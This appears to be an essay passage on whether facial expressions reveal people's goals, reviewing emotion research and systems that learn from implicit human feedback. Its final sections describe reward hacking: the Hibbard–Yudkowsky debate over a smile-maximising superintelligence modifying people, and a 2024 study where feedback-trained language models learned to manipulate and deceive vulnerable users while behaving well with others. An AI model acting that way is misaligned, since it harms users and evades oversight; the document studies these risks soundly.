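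A meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants found that the predicted expression appeared in 19 per cent of emotional episodes on average, and in 15 to 25 per cent depending on the emotion. The intensity of the expression correlated with measures of the emotion at .32. In an account by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2019), Barrett gives the example that people scowl about a quarter of the time when they are angry, and also scowl when they are concentrating.

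The same psychologists later published a fuller meta-analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021). They found an average co-occurrence of .13 when they counted only complete expressions, and .23 when they also counted partial ones. The correlation between the intensity of the expression and of the reported emotion was .30. Disgust had the strongest link, which helps slightly in interpreting Mara's grimace, and surprise had the weakest. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

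*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, a comment published in 2023, draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. It notes that the association is up to one and a half times the size of the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76 per cent of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of personality and social psychology. This does not mean that one can infer emotion from a single face, because a correlation of .30 leaves about 91 per cent of the variation in intensity unexplained.

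Low reliability matters less than one might expect. Suppose Mara is equally likely to like or dislike a new dish, and she grimaces at 20 per cent of the dishes she dislikes. What her companion can infer from her face depends on how often she also grimaces at dishes she likes.

| Mara grimaces at this share of dishes she likes | Probability of dislike if she grimaces | Probability of dislike if she doesn't |
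|---|---|---|
| 2% | 91% | 45% |
| 5% | 80% | 46% |
| 10% | 67% | 47% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |

A rare grimace can be strong evidence, although the companion learns almost nothing from its absence. The earlier calculation for Mara's soup used a 60 per cent chance that she would grimace if she preferred salad. That now looks too high, but only the ratio between her two grimacing rates affected the result. The ratio depends on specificity as well as reliability, and Barrett and colleagues found that most studies don't report how often an expression appears without its emotion, which is the number an observer needs most.

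Some expressions can appear without the feeling they are thought to show. For example, people who aren't happy can deliberately produce a "Duchenne" smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, although psychologists long took it as a sign of real happiness.

When researchers asked students in several countries to pose emotions, the poses fitted the predicted expressions better than people's spontaneous faces do. Barrett and colleagues suggest that people may pose what they believe they do rather than what they actually do. The faces in the experiments with Grace were blends of standard expressions or an actor's performance, so likelihoods estimated from them probably make real faces seem more informative than they are.

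All these figures also depend on how researchers decide that someone feels an emotion. They may assume that a snake causes fear, ask observers, or ask the participants themselves. Heart rate and similar bodily measures don't help much, because they don't reliably distinguish one emotion from another. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the studies measure agreement between human judgements rather than accuracy. But this problem could also make faces seem less reliable than they are. If a film clip fails to frighten some participants, researchers who assume it did will wrongly count their calm faces as evidence that people feel fear without showing it.

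### Regularities across the world

Another approach compares faces with situations rather than with felt emotion. *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) describes a study of six million public videos from 144 countries. Untrained raters labelled the expressions in a set of clips, and the researchers trained a neural network on these labels, then used it to identify 16 kinds of expression. Other networks labelled the context of each video, with 653 contexts ranging from weddings to weightlifting, according to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*.

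Expressions that raters would call amusement appeared more often in videos of practical jokes, awe in videos of fireworks, and triumph in videos of sport. Across 12 world regions, 70 per cent of the associations between expressions and contexts were shared, and neighbouring regions tended to be more alike. A network given the whole picture might label a scene partly by the faces in it, so the researchers repeated the analysis on three million other videos, identifying the context only from titles and descriptions, and got similar results.

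This is good evidence that facial expressions are not arbitrary. If we assume that people everywhere generally like winning at sport, it also counts against the idea that people across a whole region smile at what they hate. But the study compares contexts, and a goal-learner needs to compare people within a context. If everybody looks awed at fireworks, we can infer from an awed face only that there are fireworks. We would learn more from the one spectator who looks bored, if we knew whether bored-looking spectators tend to want to leave.

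*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* comes closer, because its participants in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 evocative videos and also reported what they felt. Their average expressions predicted the average experience of each video very well, but individuals varied a great deal, partly because they felt different things. Many expressions were more nuanced in Japan. Averaging over viewers cancels out individual differences, but a companion who can observe only Mara can't do this.

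Some expressions may mean something different in other societies. In *Facial Displays Are Tools for Social Influence* (2018), Crivelli and Fridlund describe research in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, where people interpret a wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat, while Western psychologists usually treat it as a sign of fear. Someone who relied on the Western interpretation there would mistake an attempt to frighten them for fear. These studies mostly concern how people interpret faces, but Barrett and colleagues could not find any study that had systematically measured spontaneous facial movements during emotional events in a small, remote society.

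### Faces in context

A person's face does not always show even whether something good or bad has happened to them. Aviezer and colleagues (2012), in *Body cues, not facial expressions, discriminate between intense positive and negative emotions*, showed people images of others at moments of peak emotion, including, according to The Conversation, professional tennis players who had just won or lost an important point. Viewers could tell positive from negative situations when they saw only the body, but not when they saw only the face.

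The viewers didn't notice that the faces were uninformative. When a face appeared with a body, they saw the face as positive or negative to match the body. In one version, described in Princeton University's *Don't read my lips!* (2013), researchers put winners' faces on losers' bodies, and viewers more often judged the feeling to be negative.

This result is awkward for direct perception. The viewers seemed to see joy or misery in a face that gave them no way to distinguish the two. A defender can reply that they were perceiving the whole person, and were right whenever the face and body belonged together. That seems fair, but it creates a problem for anyone who counts signals. If Mara's slumped shoulders make her face look unhappy, her companion may think that two signals agree when there is only one. However, Mara's lunch is not an extreme moment like those in the experiment.

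Goel, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2024), in *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable*, asked how much a face adds once observers know the situation. They used 604 photographs of professional actors, each paired with the written scenario that the actor was performing. About 840 people rated the emotions in the scenarios alone, a similar number rated the faces alone, and a third group rated the two together. The researchers then tried to predict the third group's ratings from the other two with this formula:

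P(e | s,f) ∝ P(e | s) · P(e | f) / P(e)

Here e is the emotion, s the situation and f the face. Dividing by P(e) stops the observer from counting the prior probability twice. The formula assumes that the situation affects the face only through the emotion, another case of conditional independence.

| Prediction based on | Correlation with ratings of face and situation together |
|---|---|
| Situation only | .865 |
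| Situation and face combined by the formula | .840 |
| Face only | .660 |

Adding the face made the predictions slightly worse, except for happiness and amusement, where the combined model did better. In three further samples, the situation-only model was the best match for 59 to 77 per cent of participants, and the face-only model for 4 to 18 per cent.

The ratings don't show that faces add nothing to context, because they measure what observers believed, and the actors had no feelings of their own about the events. The actors were also working from the scenarios, so their faces could hardly reveal a wish that the scenarios left out. Mara's face has more to add, because "She took the soup when there was salad" fits all four explanations of her choice.

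### Movement and voice

The tennis players' bodies contained information that their faces lacked, and viewers used it. These are separate findings, because a movement can contain information that nobody notices, and viewers can rely on features that contain none, as they did with the faces.

In 2016, Andrea Cavallo, Cristina Becchio and colleagues studied both questions in an experiment where people reached for a bottle, intending either to drink or to pour from it. The researchers measured the movements and asked observers to judge the intention from the reach alone. The movements differed with the intention, and observers could detect the difference, but they used only some of the features that distinguished the two kinds of reach. They did better when those features were more pronounced. Becchio's group has since modelled the "encoding" of an intention in a movement separately from its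 "readout" by an observer.

This separation is useful for a goal-learner, because a machine that measures movement precisely might find information that people miss. It also supports the suggestion that Jekyll's and Hyde's movements might differ. But whether someone means to drink or pour concerns only what they will do in the next few seconds. Mara's hand might show that she is about to carry the soup to a table without showing whether she is doing so to please her companion.

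Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who defend an updated theory of basic emotions, argue in *Debate* (Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues, 2015) that expressions unfold over time and involve the voice, gaze, posture and touch as well as the face. They say that listeners in different parts of the world readily recognise awe from the voice, but that the face alone is unlikely to signal it reliably. People can communicate gratitude by touch, but apparently not by any distinctive facial expression or vocal sound. Keltner and Cordaro expect a combination of signals to depend less on context than a facial expression does, though they call for more evidence.

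If they are right, an observer who records only Mara's face misses some of the best evidence. But listeners who recognise an emotion in a voice may still not recognise reluctance or a preference. Mara's "fine" could sound flat because she is disappointed, tired or always talks that way, and listeners might agree about how she sounds without knowing what she wants.

### From an emotion to a goal

Even if the companion could be certain of Mara's emotion, her goal would still be uncertain, because an emotion is a reaction to an outcome, while a goal ranks outcomes against each other. She may love soup but be disappointed by this one because yesterday's was better. She may also be upset about an email she read while eating.

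The two steps combine to weaken the evidence. Suppose the grimace makes it 80 per cent likely that Mara feels distaste, up from 50 per cent. Suppose also that she would rather have had salad in 70 per cent of the cases where the soup disgusts her, and in 40 per cent of the cases where it doesn't. If the grimace bears on her preference only through distaste, the probability that she wanted salad is

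0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64.

Before she grimaced, it was 0.55. A large change in the companion's belief about her emotion produced only a small change in the companion's belief about her goal.

The kind of emotion a person shows can help others infer what caused it. Van Doorn, van Kleef and van der Pligt (2015), in *Deriving meaning from others’ emotions*, asked 70 people to imagine a friend describing a trip to collect a new phone. The story said only that the friend grew angry or regretful while telling it, not what had happened. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers rated the friend's own behaviour as the cause of the emotion at 3.76 if the friend was regretful and 2.61 if the friend was angry. They rated another person as the cause at 4.71 and 5.82, respectively. A second experiment, about a car accident, added a version with no emotion, and the ratings for that version fell between those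 for anger and regret. So both emotions changed what readers inferred.

Mara's companion could reason in the same way. If she seems regretful, she probably blames her own choice, which fits a mistake or a bad habit. If she seems angry, she may blame the cook, or the companion who recommended the soup. In both cases she didn't want what she got, so whether she is angry or regretful is better evidence of how she came to choose the soup than of which dish she prefers. The experiments show how people reason about emotions, but not how often they are right. They also named the emotion, so readers didn't have to infer it from a face, which is difficult.

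### Displays as tools for influence

Inferring an emotion from a face, and then a goal from the emotion, may be the wrong approach. Crivelli and Fridlund argue that facial displays are tools for influencing other people, much like the signals of other animals, rather than expressions of anything inside us. On this account, a smile invites play or friendliness, a pout recruits help or protection, and a scowl presses the other person to give way. A scrunched nose, which basic emotion theory links to disgust, signals rejection of the way an interaction is going.

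Studies suggest that facial displays depend heavily on who is watching. Ten-pin bowlers smiled when they turned to face their friends, rather than when they made a strike. Barrett and colleagues report that only 8 of 55 judo fighters in one study, and 25 of 119 in another, produced a Duchenne smile just after winning a match. All eight in the first study were interacting with someone at the time, and such interaction predicted smiling better than the fighters' reported happiness did. In another experiment, people left a laboratory and found a bright green room where there had been a corridor. They looked more surprised if they were with a friend than if they were alone or with a stranger, but didn't report feeling more surprised.

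People also make faces when they are alone. Crivelli and Fridlund explain this by saying that we imagine an audience, or treat a pet or a broken vending machine as one. Experiments support this to some extent, since people's faces change when they believe someone elsewhere is watching the same film. But Crivelli and Fridlund's theory is hard to refute if they can assume an imaginary audience whenever there is no real one. The psychologist James Russell similarly criticizes basic emotion theorists for explaining a missing expression by a social rule against showing it.

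Keltner and Cordaro accept that displays signal intentions, but argue that the intentions and the felt emotion usually go together, so that someone who smiles to be friendly is often happy too. They concede that the predicted facial movements correlate with reported feelings at only about .25 to .40, and that context and intention help shape an expression. The two sides agree on much, and disagree mainly about whether emotion explains anything that the social situation doesn't.

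In the same exchange, Fridlund says that a smile may make friendly contact more likely in a particular setting, and that this effect is the reason to call it friendly. He compares displays to moves in a negotiation. A threatening face indicates that an attack may follow if the other person doesn't back down. A smile is therefore evidence of what someone may do next, depending on how the other person responds, and not evidence that they are happy, let alone that they like their food.

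This changes which of Mara's goals her face gives evidence about. If she smiles at her companion over the soup, the smile suggests that she wants the lunch to go pleasantly, which fits the explanation that she took the soup to please her companion. If she grimaces at her companion, she may be asking for sympathy, or for a different recommendation next time. These inferences don't depend on identifying an emotion first, so a weak link between faces and emotions would not weaken them. Holler's *Facial clues to conversational intentions* similarly describes facial signals as part of how people make requests, proposals and complaints. A raised eyebrow that helps Mara ask for the salt may be very good evidence of her goal even if it reveals hardly anything about her emotions.

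An observer who accepts this account has to know whom a display is for. A camera that records Mara's face but not her companion's leaves out half of the exchange. And if Mara's display is meant for someone, she can change it when it suits her.

### Does expression add to choice and context?

A system that learns people's goals usually has data on what someone chose and something about the situation. To test whether expressions improve predictions that already use both, researchers would need a measure of people's goals that doesn't depend on those expressions. They could predict this measure from choices and context, then add the expressions and check whether predictions improve for people who weren't in the training data.

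None of the studies of faces described above did this. The comparison by Goel and colleagues has the right form, but it predicts observers' opinions about emotions. The experiments with Grace likewise tested only what observers infer. *From seeing to showing*, a review of how the brain produces expressions, reports that research has focused more on how people perceive expressions than on how they produce them.

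Signals other than faces have come closer. Chang and colleagues predicted readers' stated preferences better with mouse and gaze data than with context alone. Echenique and colleagues used response times to predict other choices better than they could from choices alone. Both results make it more plausible that faces could help too, but people can fake a facial expression for an audience more easily than a response time.

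An experimenter could test faces by assigning people goals. Half the participants would be promised £20 if a machine serves soup, and the other half £20 if it serves salad. The machine would then serve one at random, so nobody makes a choice, and everyone who gets soup is in the same situation apart from the private promise. If a model trained on some participants' faces can predict which promise the others received, their faces carry information about goals that choice and context do not. Repeating the experiment with participants alone, with a friend and with a stranger would show how much the result depends on the audience. The experimenter would still be assuming that participants want the £20, and facial expressions that reveal a desire for money may not reveal a mild preference for salad.

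## Learning what expressions mean, and whether it stays true in use

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, ran an experiment much like the one with the soup machine and used the recordings to teach a program what faces mean. They wanted robots to learn from the scowls and smiles that people produce anyway, without asking anyone to teach. The program had to find rules such as "people smile when they get what they want" for itself, from recordings of people whose goals the researchers thought they knew.

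### Fixing goals by payment

Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned +6 for picking up a passenger, −1 for hitting a roadblock and −5 for hitting a parked car, and each watcher's pay was proportional to the taxi's earnings. The researchers had set the taxi's imperfect route in advance. They told the watchers that their reactions were being recorded for research, but not how the recordings would be used.

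The watchers made no choices, so the researchers didn't need to assume anything about how well people pursue their goals. They assumed instead that, because of the payment, each watcher wanted the taxi to do whatever earned money.

Before training the program, six of the researchers tried its task themselves. Each watched a recording of every watcher's face alongside a map on which coloured patches hid what the objects were, then ranked the three kinds of object by reward. They scored the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse and 0 on average for guessing. With three objects, τ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by three.

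The six researchers averaged .209, meaning they put about 60 per cent of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Only one was reliably better than chance, scoring .569, or about 78 per cent of pairs. That score suggests the faces contained enough information to rank the objects, but most of the researchers couldn't use it. A defender of direct perception could fairly object that the coloured patches removed the context that ordinary perception depends on.

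The program used existing software to measure the movements of the face and head in each frame of video. A neural network then took the measurements from around each event and gave a probability for each of the three rewards. It received no information about the taxi or the map, so that the researchers could later use it with other tasks. To rank the objects, they began by treating all six possible rankings as equally probable, and updated them after each event:

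P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) · P(m)

Here m is a ranking, q is the event and x is the watcher's reaction. If people tend to look unhappy when the taxi reaches a blue patch, rankings that put blue last become more probable.

The researchers had held back one episode from each watcher, and on these episodes the network ranked the objects significantly better than chance (p = .0024). The network had also trained on the researchers' notes on when people smiled, pouted, nodded and so on, but a version trained without the notes beat chance too (p = .0207). Both versions had trained on other recordings of the same people. In a live test with ten new people, the taxi adjusted its driving to whichever ranking seemed most probable at the time. In nine of the ten sessions it earned more than a random driver would, and in seven it ended up favouring a ranking that leads to the best driving.

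Cui and colleagues also tried the network on a robot that sorted rubbish, which earned +2 for recycling a can and −1 for recycling anything else. Fourteen of the original watchers observed the robot, again for a share of its earnings. The network scored how positive their faces looked, and the average scores ranked eight of the robot's performances with τ = .70 (p = .034). This result is encouraging for an early demonstration with so few people.

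### Where the assumption went

Training the network required correct labels but no assumption about what smiles mean. The labels were correct only if the watchers wanted what the researchers paid them to want. If some watchers had found crashes funny enough to give up a little money to see one, the network would have learned that their delighted faces meant a loss. Testing it on the held-back recordings would not have revealed the mistake, because those recordings were labelled in the same way.

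The sign flip also remains possible. People who hated money and had reversed facial expressions would have produced the same recordings and test scores as ordinary people. We rule this out only because we are confident that people like being paid. That premise is much easier to defend than one about grimaces, but part of the evidence for it is that people choose to work for wages, which is evidence only if they plan competently.

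A more practical problem is that every watcher had the same pay scheme, and people may wince at a crash even when it doesn't lose them money. The sorting-robot task doesn't rule this out, because recycling a can seems right and recycling the wrong thing seems wrong even without pay. Paying half the watchers for crashes would separate reactions to the money from reactions to the event itself, as the opposite promises do in the soup-machine experiment.

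The mapping must also carry over to goals that nobody has paid people to have. The sorting robot experiment tested only whether it carries over from one paid goal to another in the same people. Mara's wish for salad is mild and unpaid, and it competes with her wish to please the companion who is watching her. The people who watched the taxi sat in an isolated room with nothing else to look at. Cui and colleagues point out that people are usually busy with their own tasks, so a program would also have to work out what a face is reacting to. They also did not model changing expectations. For example, someone who has just seen the taxi hit three parked cars may look relieved when it only hits a roadblock.

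### Buttons and ratings

Other researchers have asked people for the labels. Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016), in *Face valuing*, built a program that chose grips for a simulated hand, a task inspired by prosthetic arms. One trained user pressed a button whenever the grip was wrong, and the program learned which of the user's expressions came before a press. Over 15 grasps of unfamiliar objects, it needed 137.4 presses on average, compared with 623.6 for a program without access to the user's face. It had learned to keep changing grips until the user's expression signalled approval.

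The researchers asked the user to be as expressive as possible and to use simple, repeatable expressions, so the expressions worked as a code. A user who consistently scowled to mean "yes" could have trained the program just as well.

In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), 498 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam trained a program to play a Mario video game by pressing one key for good moves and another for bad ones. The researchers used these keypresses as labels to train a neural network to predict from a visitor's face which key they had pressed. For visitors not in its training data, the network was right 66 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the conditions, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

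In *Learning via social awareness* (2018), Jaques, McCleary and colleagues used seven people's ratings to decide which facial expressions to treat as good. In a pilot study, a camera recorded these people while they rated the quality of computer-generated sketches. Ratings correlated positively with contentment (.58) and amusement (.55), and negatively with concentration (−.58) and sadness (−.41). The researchers then trained the sketching program on the faces of 28 other people, rewarding it for contentment and amusement and penalising it for concentration and sadness.

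All three studies used people's deliberate verdicts to learn what their faces meant. A sceptic could say that the verdict identifies the goal and the face only predicts the verdict. Predicting the verdict can still be useful, since people soon tire of pressing buttons. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) avoided collecting verdicts by using a network already trained to recognise expressions and treating its output as praise or criticism. They warn that when the network misreads a face, the program receives praise in place of criticism, or the reverse.

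### What has followed

Much of the recent work tests whether a face shows that something has gone wrong, which is a narrower question than what the person wants. In *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*, Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026) invited teams to answer it from webcam videos of people who weren't in the training data. One task used videos of 45 people who watched clips, some of which showed a robot or a person failing at something. The other used videos of 29 people who watched clips that stopped before the outcome, then predicted whether things would end well.

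The organisers' own systems did little better than chance. On the first task, accuracy averaged over the two kinds of clip was 50.4 per cent, where guessing would give 50. On the second, the system scored a randomly chosen "poorly" higher than a randomly chosen "well" 56 per cent of the time. Three teams submitted valid models, and each beat the organisers' system on at least one task.

The labels in the first task came from the clips, and those in the second came from the viewers' predictions, so neither set shows what the viewers wanted. *Why the face?* (2025), a similar study of bystanders, defines an error as an action that doesn't go as intended. Its examples include a robot falling over while playing soccer, which a viewer may enjoy even though it keeps the robot from doing its task.

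People react to robots' mistakes outside the laboratory. In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), 97.67 per cent of a robot's errors produced a reaction, although the reactions took many forms. People also volunteered information about 58 per cent of the errors, which may be more useful than a facial expression. However, a high rate of reaction shows only that the signal is reliable in Barrett and colleagues' sense, not that it is specific.

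Learning one person's reactions may be easier than learning everyone's. In *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025), models could recognise repeated errors across different interactions with the same person, but the researchers didn't test them on new people. Such models suit a companion or household robot better than one that serves strangers in a canteen.

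In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), a simulated robot arm learned from decoded brain signals, rather than facial expressions, to move objects around obstacles. It did about as well as an arm trained with a detailed reward that the researchers had written by hand. Brain signals are harder to fake than smiles, but someone still has to establish which of them mean disapproval.

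Chatbot developers have also started using people's reactions. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) builds on a method that adds gaze data to a model for predicting which answers people prefer. Eye-tracking is expensive, so the earlier method uses another model to predict, from the text alone, where readers would look. These predictions may help by marking the words readers generally dwell on, but they can't reveal what a particular reader wants because they aren't based on that reader's gaze. The preference model's labels are still annotators' stated preferences.

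*WildReward* (2026) uses a written rubric, in effect an expression rule, to decide which user replies to a chatbot show satisfaction. A reply that builds on the answer with clear enthusiasm counts as positive, while "Okay, next question" counts as unclear. For unclear replies, the grader may consider the quality of the chatbot's answer instead, so some scores reflect the grader's opinion rather than the user's reaction.

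### Labels are human answers

Keypresses, ratings and rubrics all record judgements that people made on request. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong describes the regress this creates. Training a program to discount lies requires labelled examples of lies, and those labels are human statements too. If Mara labels her own polite remarks, we have to trust her about when she is being sincere. If other people label them, we are using their biased judgement to correct hers. Labels for emotions have the same problem.

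Armstrong accepts the point, but replies that everything we train an AI on consists of human answers of some sort, and that some ways of using those answers still work better than others. He suggests that we first choose the main emotions and personal narratives we care about and train a program to recognise them, before it interprets what people say and starts asking its own questions.

He thinks emotions are a good place to start because we already use them to tell preferences from biases. If a shopper offers less for something after hearing a low random number, most people call that a bias. If the shopper offers less because the seller was insulting and the exchange will be broadcast, the lower offer seems rational. The shopper makes the same low offer both times, but only the insult affects something the shopper cares about.

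Armstrong calls this a suspicion and has no experiment to support it. It seems sensible, because the regress doesn't make all labels equally doubtful. Few people would dispute a label based on payment, for example, and it doesn't require the watchers to report anything. But payment works only for goals that a researcher can create, so it can't provide labels for the tastes Mara already has.

### When people know that their faces count

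A correct mapping can stop being correct once people know about it. Li and colleagues told about half of their museum visitors that the program would learn from their faces as well as their keypresses, although it learned only from the keypresses. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard that compared their program with those of the family or friends training beside them. The table gives the network's accuracy in telling good feedback from bad by the visitor's face.

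| | Not told that faces counted | Told that faces counted |
|---|---|---|
| No leaderboard | 66% | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% | 78% |

Visitors who thought their faces counted moved their mouths more, which Li and colleagues conclude was exaggeration. Competition made almost the whole face more active. When the researchers trained game-playing programs on the network's predictions alone, the programs did only slightly better than with random feedback in three of the four groups. In the group with both the leaderboard and the instruction about faces, the programs scored about 10, while programs trained on the actual keypresses, simplified to good or bad, scored about 20.

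On the social-influence view of displays, we would expect this exaggeration, with a machine as the audience. It helped here because the visitors wanted the program to learn. But if Mara finds out that a grimace brings her a free replacement, she has a reason to grimace at good soup. Cui and colleagues describe a similar risk with a hospital robot that has to get through busy corridors. Someone who knows that the robot adapts to reactions could manipulate it, leaving everyone else in the corridor worse off.

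The people who took part in Cui and colleagues' study didn't know that their facial expressions would be used for teaching. A company that sold a robot that learns from faces could hardly keep this secret from its users, and Cui and colleagues list capturing people's reactions without consent among the misuses of their method. Honest use therefore changes one of the conditions under which the network learned, because users would know that the robot was learning from their faces.

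Expressions can also drift when nobody is trying to influence anything. Jaques and colleagues found that people looked sadder and less absorbed as they saw more sketches. Some people smiled at the idea of an AI that draws or at their own face on the webcam, and one smiled broadly at a scribble.

### Smiles without satisfaction

A learner rewarded for smiles affects the people it learns from. The sketching program came to draw cats with larger, smiling faces. People chose its new sketches over the old program's 2,843 times to 1,770, so in this case more smiles went with better drawings.

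An expression may become a weaker sign of what a person wants once a robot is rewarded for producing it. Suppose a canteen robot earns a reward whenever Mara smiles, and she smiles at 70 per cent of the dishes she likes and 30 per cent of those she dislikes. Serving her a dish she likes instead of one she dislikes raises the robot's chance of a reward by 40 percentage points. If the robot learns to tell jokes as it serves, and she then smiles at 90 per cent of the dishes she likes and 85 per cent of those she dislikes, the difference falls to 5 points. Her smiles are still sincere, because the jokes amuse her, but the robot now has little incentive to learn her tastes and bring her the right lunch.

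A much larger version of this worry goes back to Bill Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). Hibbard thought laws for intelligent machines would always be ambiguous, and that it would be better to give the machines good motives. He proposed first building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines learned into far more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them.

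Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected that vast numbers of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a machine's goal, and that the machine would appear to work until it had the power to make them. Hibbard (2003) quoted his message in a mailing-list reply. In a 2006 draft, Yudkowsky asked whether the machine would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley-faces.

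Hibbard (2006) answered that a superintelligent machine would recognise human expressions better than people can, and that pictures of smiley-faces would certainly not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, from the same year, he accused Yudkowsky of assuming a machine that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a smiley-face from a person.

Yudkowsky (2006) replied that the machine could easily tell a human smile from a molecular smiley-face, but might not classify them as we would like. In his essay *Magical Categories*, people train a machine on three smiles, marked positive, and on various frowns, cats and vehicles, marked negative. The machine later encounters a molecular smiley-face. It can detect that this differs from a human smile, but the training examples are consistent with either counting it as a smile or not. Yudkowsky's first reply adds that nobody would correct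 the mistake of counting such things as smiles during training, because the machine would be too weak to make them until it was too late.

Hibbard gave a better answer in his last message of the exchange than in his remark about smiley-faces. He pointed out that people broadly agree about how to classify things, and argued that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify things the same way. By 2004 he had already replaced hard-wired recognition with a system that keeps learning what happiness is from people's agreement. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would recur, since the machine could manufacture agreement, for example with tiny speakers that play sounds of approval.

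Hibbard's side of the argument about recognition looks stronger now that AI models can tell a smiley-face from a happy person and usually classify unfamiliar pictures much as people do. But Yudkowsky also argued that a perfect concept of a smile wouldn't be enough. A weak machine could get smiles only by pleasing people, but a powerful one could fix their faces into permanent smiles. Smiles are good evidence of satisfaction as long as satisfying people is the easiest way to produce them, and a machine that maximises smiles will use any easier way it finds.

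In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted a related mistake. He now thought the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, and he considered the argument about smiley faces moot. Recognising expressions perfectly wouldn't prevent the machine from modifying people. The modified people might be truly satisfied, but not with what they had originally wanted.

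Chatbots already learn from users' reactions on a more modest scale. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to predict how often users would respond to an answer with a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates to the chatbot, its predictions correlated at .95 with the actual rate. That figure measures how well the model predicts the reaction, not whether the reaction reflects what users want. The researchers warn that the model mostly captures a positive tone, and they combine it with separate checks for qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy.

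Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to do so through manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with the rest. A developer who examined conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would find one vulnerable user on average, and that user would probably have rated the chatbot highly.
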